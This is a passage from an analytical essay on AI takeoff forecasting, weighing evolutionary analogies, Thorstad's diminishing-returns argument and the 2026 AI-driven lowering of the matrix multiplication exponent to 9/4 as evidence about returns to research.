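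The figure of 13% is especially doubtful. A language model extracted 795 of the 935 tests from papers, and 15.3% of these were beneficial. None of the 140 that Spiro collected by hand were. Spiro attributes this gap to the hand-collected tests only removing components, while the others included substitutions that could improve performance. But the 13% covers only removals. If all 140 hand-collected tests are among the 568 removals, about 17% of the other removals were beneficial, so substitutions can't explain the difference.

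Ablations also differ from a search for improvements, because researchers usually remove a component to find out whether a finished design needs it. If a removal improves the design, the component was harmful, which is different from a new idea working.

For takeoff, the most important question is whether improvements have become rarer or smaller over time. Spiro found a significant difference between designs from 2014–2018 and those from 2019–2024 in 594 tests, but the difference was no longer significant when all 935 tests were included. The study does report that the number of named AI designs is levelling off, with 125 by 2024 and a projected maximum of about 142. This is little evidence about returns, because a single new design may improve efficiency more than dozens of others. The projected maximum also comes from fitting a curve with a ceiling, and such curves repeatedly put the ceiling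 too low in the LTEE.

### Engineers and natural selection

Yudkowsky argues that evolution can still set an upper limit on how hard intelligence is to build. Natural selection is slow and has no foresight, so each step towards intelligence should be easier for engineers than it was for selection. For example, freely rotating wheels are very efficient, but evolution has produced them only a handful of times, including in ATP synthase, a molecule that helps supply cells with energy. Selection can build a wheel only if each intermediate stage is useful, whereas an engineer can imagine the finished wheel and work backwards.

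The same may be true of steps that took evolution a very long time. Complex cells and many-celled organisms each took about a billion years to evolve, but engineers have had no comparable trouble making complicated machines from complicated parts. However, they have not yet built a machine that fully reproduces itself.

Yudkowsky's limit applies to the difficulty of each step, but *r* depends on how quickly the steps get harder. Suppose natural selection needed 100 units of effort for each of two equal steps, and engineers need 1 unit for the first and 50 for the second. Both steps are easier for the engineers, yet their returns per unit of effort fall fiftyfold, while those of natural selection stay constant.

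Yudkowsky considers a similar case, in which engineers take 80 years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus* and another 90 years to match *Homo sapiens*. This would astonish him, because even humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structure, so most of the work should be finished by the *Homo erectus* stage. If it happened, he would suspect that the engineers had reached the earlier level with a method that did not generalise, as they did with chess programs.

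AI seems to be following a different route from evolution. The research agents in the previous section do well when a task has a clear score but have trouble inventing new methods. No hominin had that combination, so the time evolution took between two hominin species is a poor guide to how long the corresponding stretch of AI development will take.

### Causal models and historical analogies

Yudkowsky doesn't think AI has to follow any particular curve from history. After the invention of the printing press, the number of books written in Europe rose faster than exponentially, while in many sciences, exponentially growing investment may have produced only steady progress. Each process had its own causes, so he recommends modelling those causes instead of picking the curve that seems most similar to AI or counting how often each type of curve occurs.

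Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why a chart of computing power showed growth continuing at the same pace after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky objects that the pace depends on the engineers, so faster engineers should change it. Minds a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds, and he sees no reason why they would still need 18 months to double the power of their chips.

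Economists have a similar objection, called the Lucas critique. A relationship observed under one policy may break down when the policy changes, as the trade-off between inflation and unemployment did in the 1970s. The LTEE's exponent likewise depends on scarce glucose, daily dilution and the lack of gene exchange. A causal model can show how the result would change under other conditions. In the model based on diminishing-returns epistasis, for example, the exponent doubles if improvements spread instantly.

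Hanson, who described the growth modes, prefers to start from history. People who plan a project in detail tend to underestimate how long it will take, and they do better by asking how long similar projects took. Hanson also warns that plausible mechanisms are far too easy to invent, so people should test them first where good data exist.

The LTEE supports this warning. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* found that models based on quite different causes could fit the experiment's slowing curve. A causal model of AI research would also need more evidence than a curve, such as the experiments that Ho and Whitfill propose.

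Both sides of the takeoff debate use arguments from evolution that rely on unproven accounts of what selection favoured in hominins. Neuron counts also don't reliably track intelligence across species. An African elephant has about 250 billion neurons, compared with a human's 86 billion, so ranking animals by neuron count is weak support for expecting AI to become more capable as it gets larger.

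Biological and AI rates may measure different parts of the process. Evolution shaped the brain, which learned from experience. In AI, researchers design a system, and the system does most of its learning during training. If evolution corresponds to the researchers' work, its rate might be evidence about the speed of research, but if it corresponds to training, its rate is evidence about what happens in a single training run.

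### The jump that culture made possible

This distinction matters for the argument that AI will suddenly leap ahead, as humans did once culture began to preserve learning that used to be lost when each person died. If a brain makes two adjustments a second, it makes more than 1.2 billion in 20 years. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of them, each generation still passes on more than 100,000 adjustments for every round of genetic change.

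AI developers have no comparable loss to recover. They may discard what one model has learned when they train the next from scratch, but reusing all of it would save little computing power. If each model takes ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together take only about 11% as much as the newest.

The cause of the human jump is therefore unlikely to produce a similar jump in AI. AI could still improve rapidly by automating research or producing better training data for its successors, but the evidence for that has to come from studying AI.

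The explanation is incomplete even for humans, because many other animals learn from their parents without building up technology. Perhaps the important change came when each generation began to pass on more than it had received. Biologists do not know why this happened in humans.

### Does every search run out of easy ideas?

The strongest argument for diminishing returns in AI relies on the history of research rather than on biology. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

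Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because the shortage of easy discoveries comes from the problem itself, regardless of who is working on it. Even a small decline would add up over many rounds of self-improvement. If each round brought 5% less improvement than the one before, the fiftieth would bring about 8% as much as the first.

However, one of Thorstad's main examples implies returns far above the takeoff threshold. Computer chip capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21.5 times, while the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold. To keep up this pace, research input must have grown about 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an *r* of about 5.

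Chip research could not have caused a takeoff by itself, because someone also has to build factories and supply them with materials and energy. But the example shows that research can get much harder while *r* stays well above 1.

Thorstad also objects that chip capacity is a poor measure of intelligence. Transistor counts on leading chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reserve modelling, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance. As with Elo ratings and bacterial fitness, the conclusion depends on the scale. Thorstad reasonably asks those who expect an intelligence explosion to say which scale they mean and why growth on it would give AI the powers they predict.

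### A plateau in matrix multiplication

The history of matrix multiplication shows that it can be hard to tell whether a method can't be improved further or people just haven't found out how. The ordinary way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices (grids of numbers) takes about *n*³ operations, and mathematicians have long tried to reduce the exponent. It can't fall below 2, because the answer contains *n*² numbers.

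Volker Strassen reduced the matrix multiplication exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and decades of further work had brought it to about 2.371 by 2024, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Progress had become very slow. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that the latest record at the time had brought researchers to the limit of the method they had relied on for decades.

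OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics lowered the matrix multiplication exponent to below 2.258 in late September 2026, and to 9/4, or 2.25, on October 2. Several mathematicians then proved the result in other ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave a concrete procedure. For matrices with a million rows and columns, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 cuts the number of operations about fivefold, ignoring constant factors. Those factors can be large, and Maier does not expect the result to change practical computing.

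One group of mathematicians also proved that the new kind of argument could not get below 9/4. Like the limit researchers had reached in 2021, this one applied to a single method, and a different method might still have done better. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that no method can get below 9/4. For any *n* of at least 2, multiplying the matrices takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions.

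The plateau near 2.37 therefore came from the searchers' methods, while the one at 2.25 comes from the problem itself. Nobody could have distinguished the two from the record of past improvements. A forecaster who fitted a curve to that record in 2024 might have expected a limit just below 2.37, although more than a fifth of the possible improvement on Strassen's exponent still remained. Many researchers made the opposite error and expected the exponent to reach 2.

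Thorstad's claim that difficulty is a property of the problem is therefore only partly right. More capable researchers can't get past 9/4, but AI, a new kind of searcher, got past a barrier that had held back human mathematicians for decades. We can't infer the returns to AI research effort from this case, because we know the date of each exponent but not how much work went into it. It is also a single problem, noticed because AI succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate how often AI breaks through such plateaus.

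### Comparing months with decades

Matrix multiplication also shows that comparing AI progress over months with earlier progress over decades can be misleading. The table gives the average yearly fall in the exponent over four intervals.

| Interval | Fall in the exponent | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 to 2024 | 0.44 | 0.008 |
| 2024 to October 2, 2026 | 0.12 | about 0.05 |
| Late September to October 2, 2026 | 0.008 | about 0.4 |
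| After October 2, 2026 | 0 | 0 |

Progress in the last days before October 2 was about 50 times as fast as the average from 1969 to 2024. AI did speed up the search, but this ratio exaggerates the change because the short interval was chosen to include a discovery, while the longer period also includes years in which nothing happened. Extending the short trend would have put the exponent at 2 by the middle of 2027, which is impossible.

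Measurement error causes a similar problem even when progress is steady. Suppose software efficiency triples every year, and the error in comparing two systems is about 10%. If the systems are a month apart, the measured rate could be anything from a yearly loss of about 10% to a tenfold yearly gain. If they are ten years apart, the same error gives a rate between 2.97-fold and 3.03-fold a year. The error can make progress look slower or faster than it is, but a month with an apparent tenfold rate is more likely to make the news.

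A short record also gives little information about the shape of the curve. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* compared several models of adaptation using 66 yeast strains that had evolved for about 500 generations, with fitness measured at only two points. A power law was the most probable model, but the data could not rule out any of the others. Tests on another 230 strains gave the same result.

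Even several decades of growth can be too short a period to extrapolate from. Thorstad gives the example of the world's population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model published in 1960 fitted the accelerating growth and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. A 2019 United Nations projection instead shows it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.
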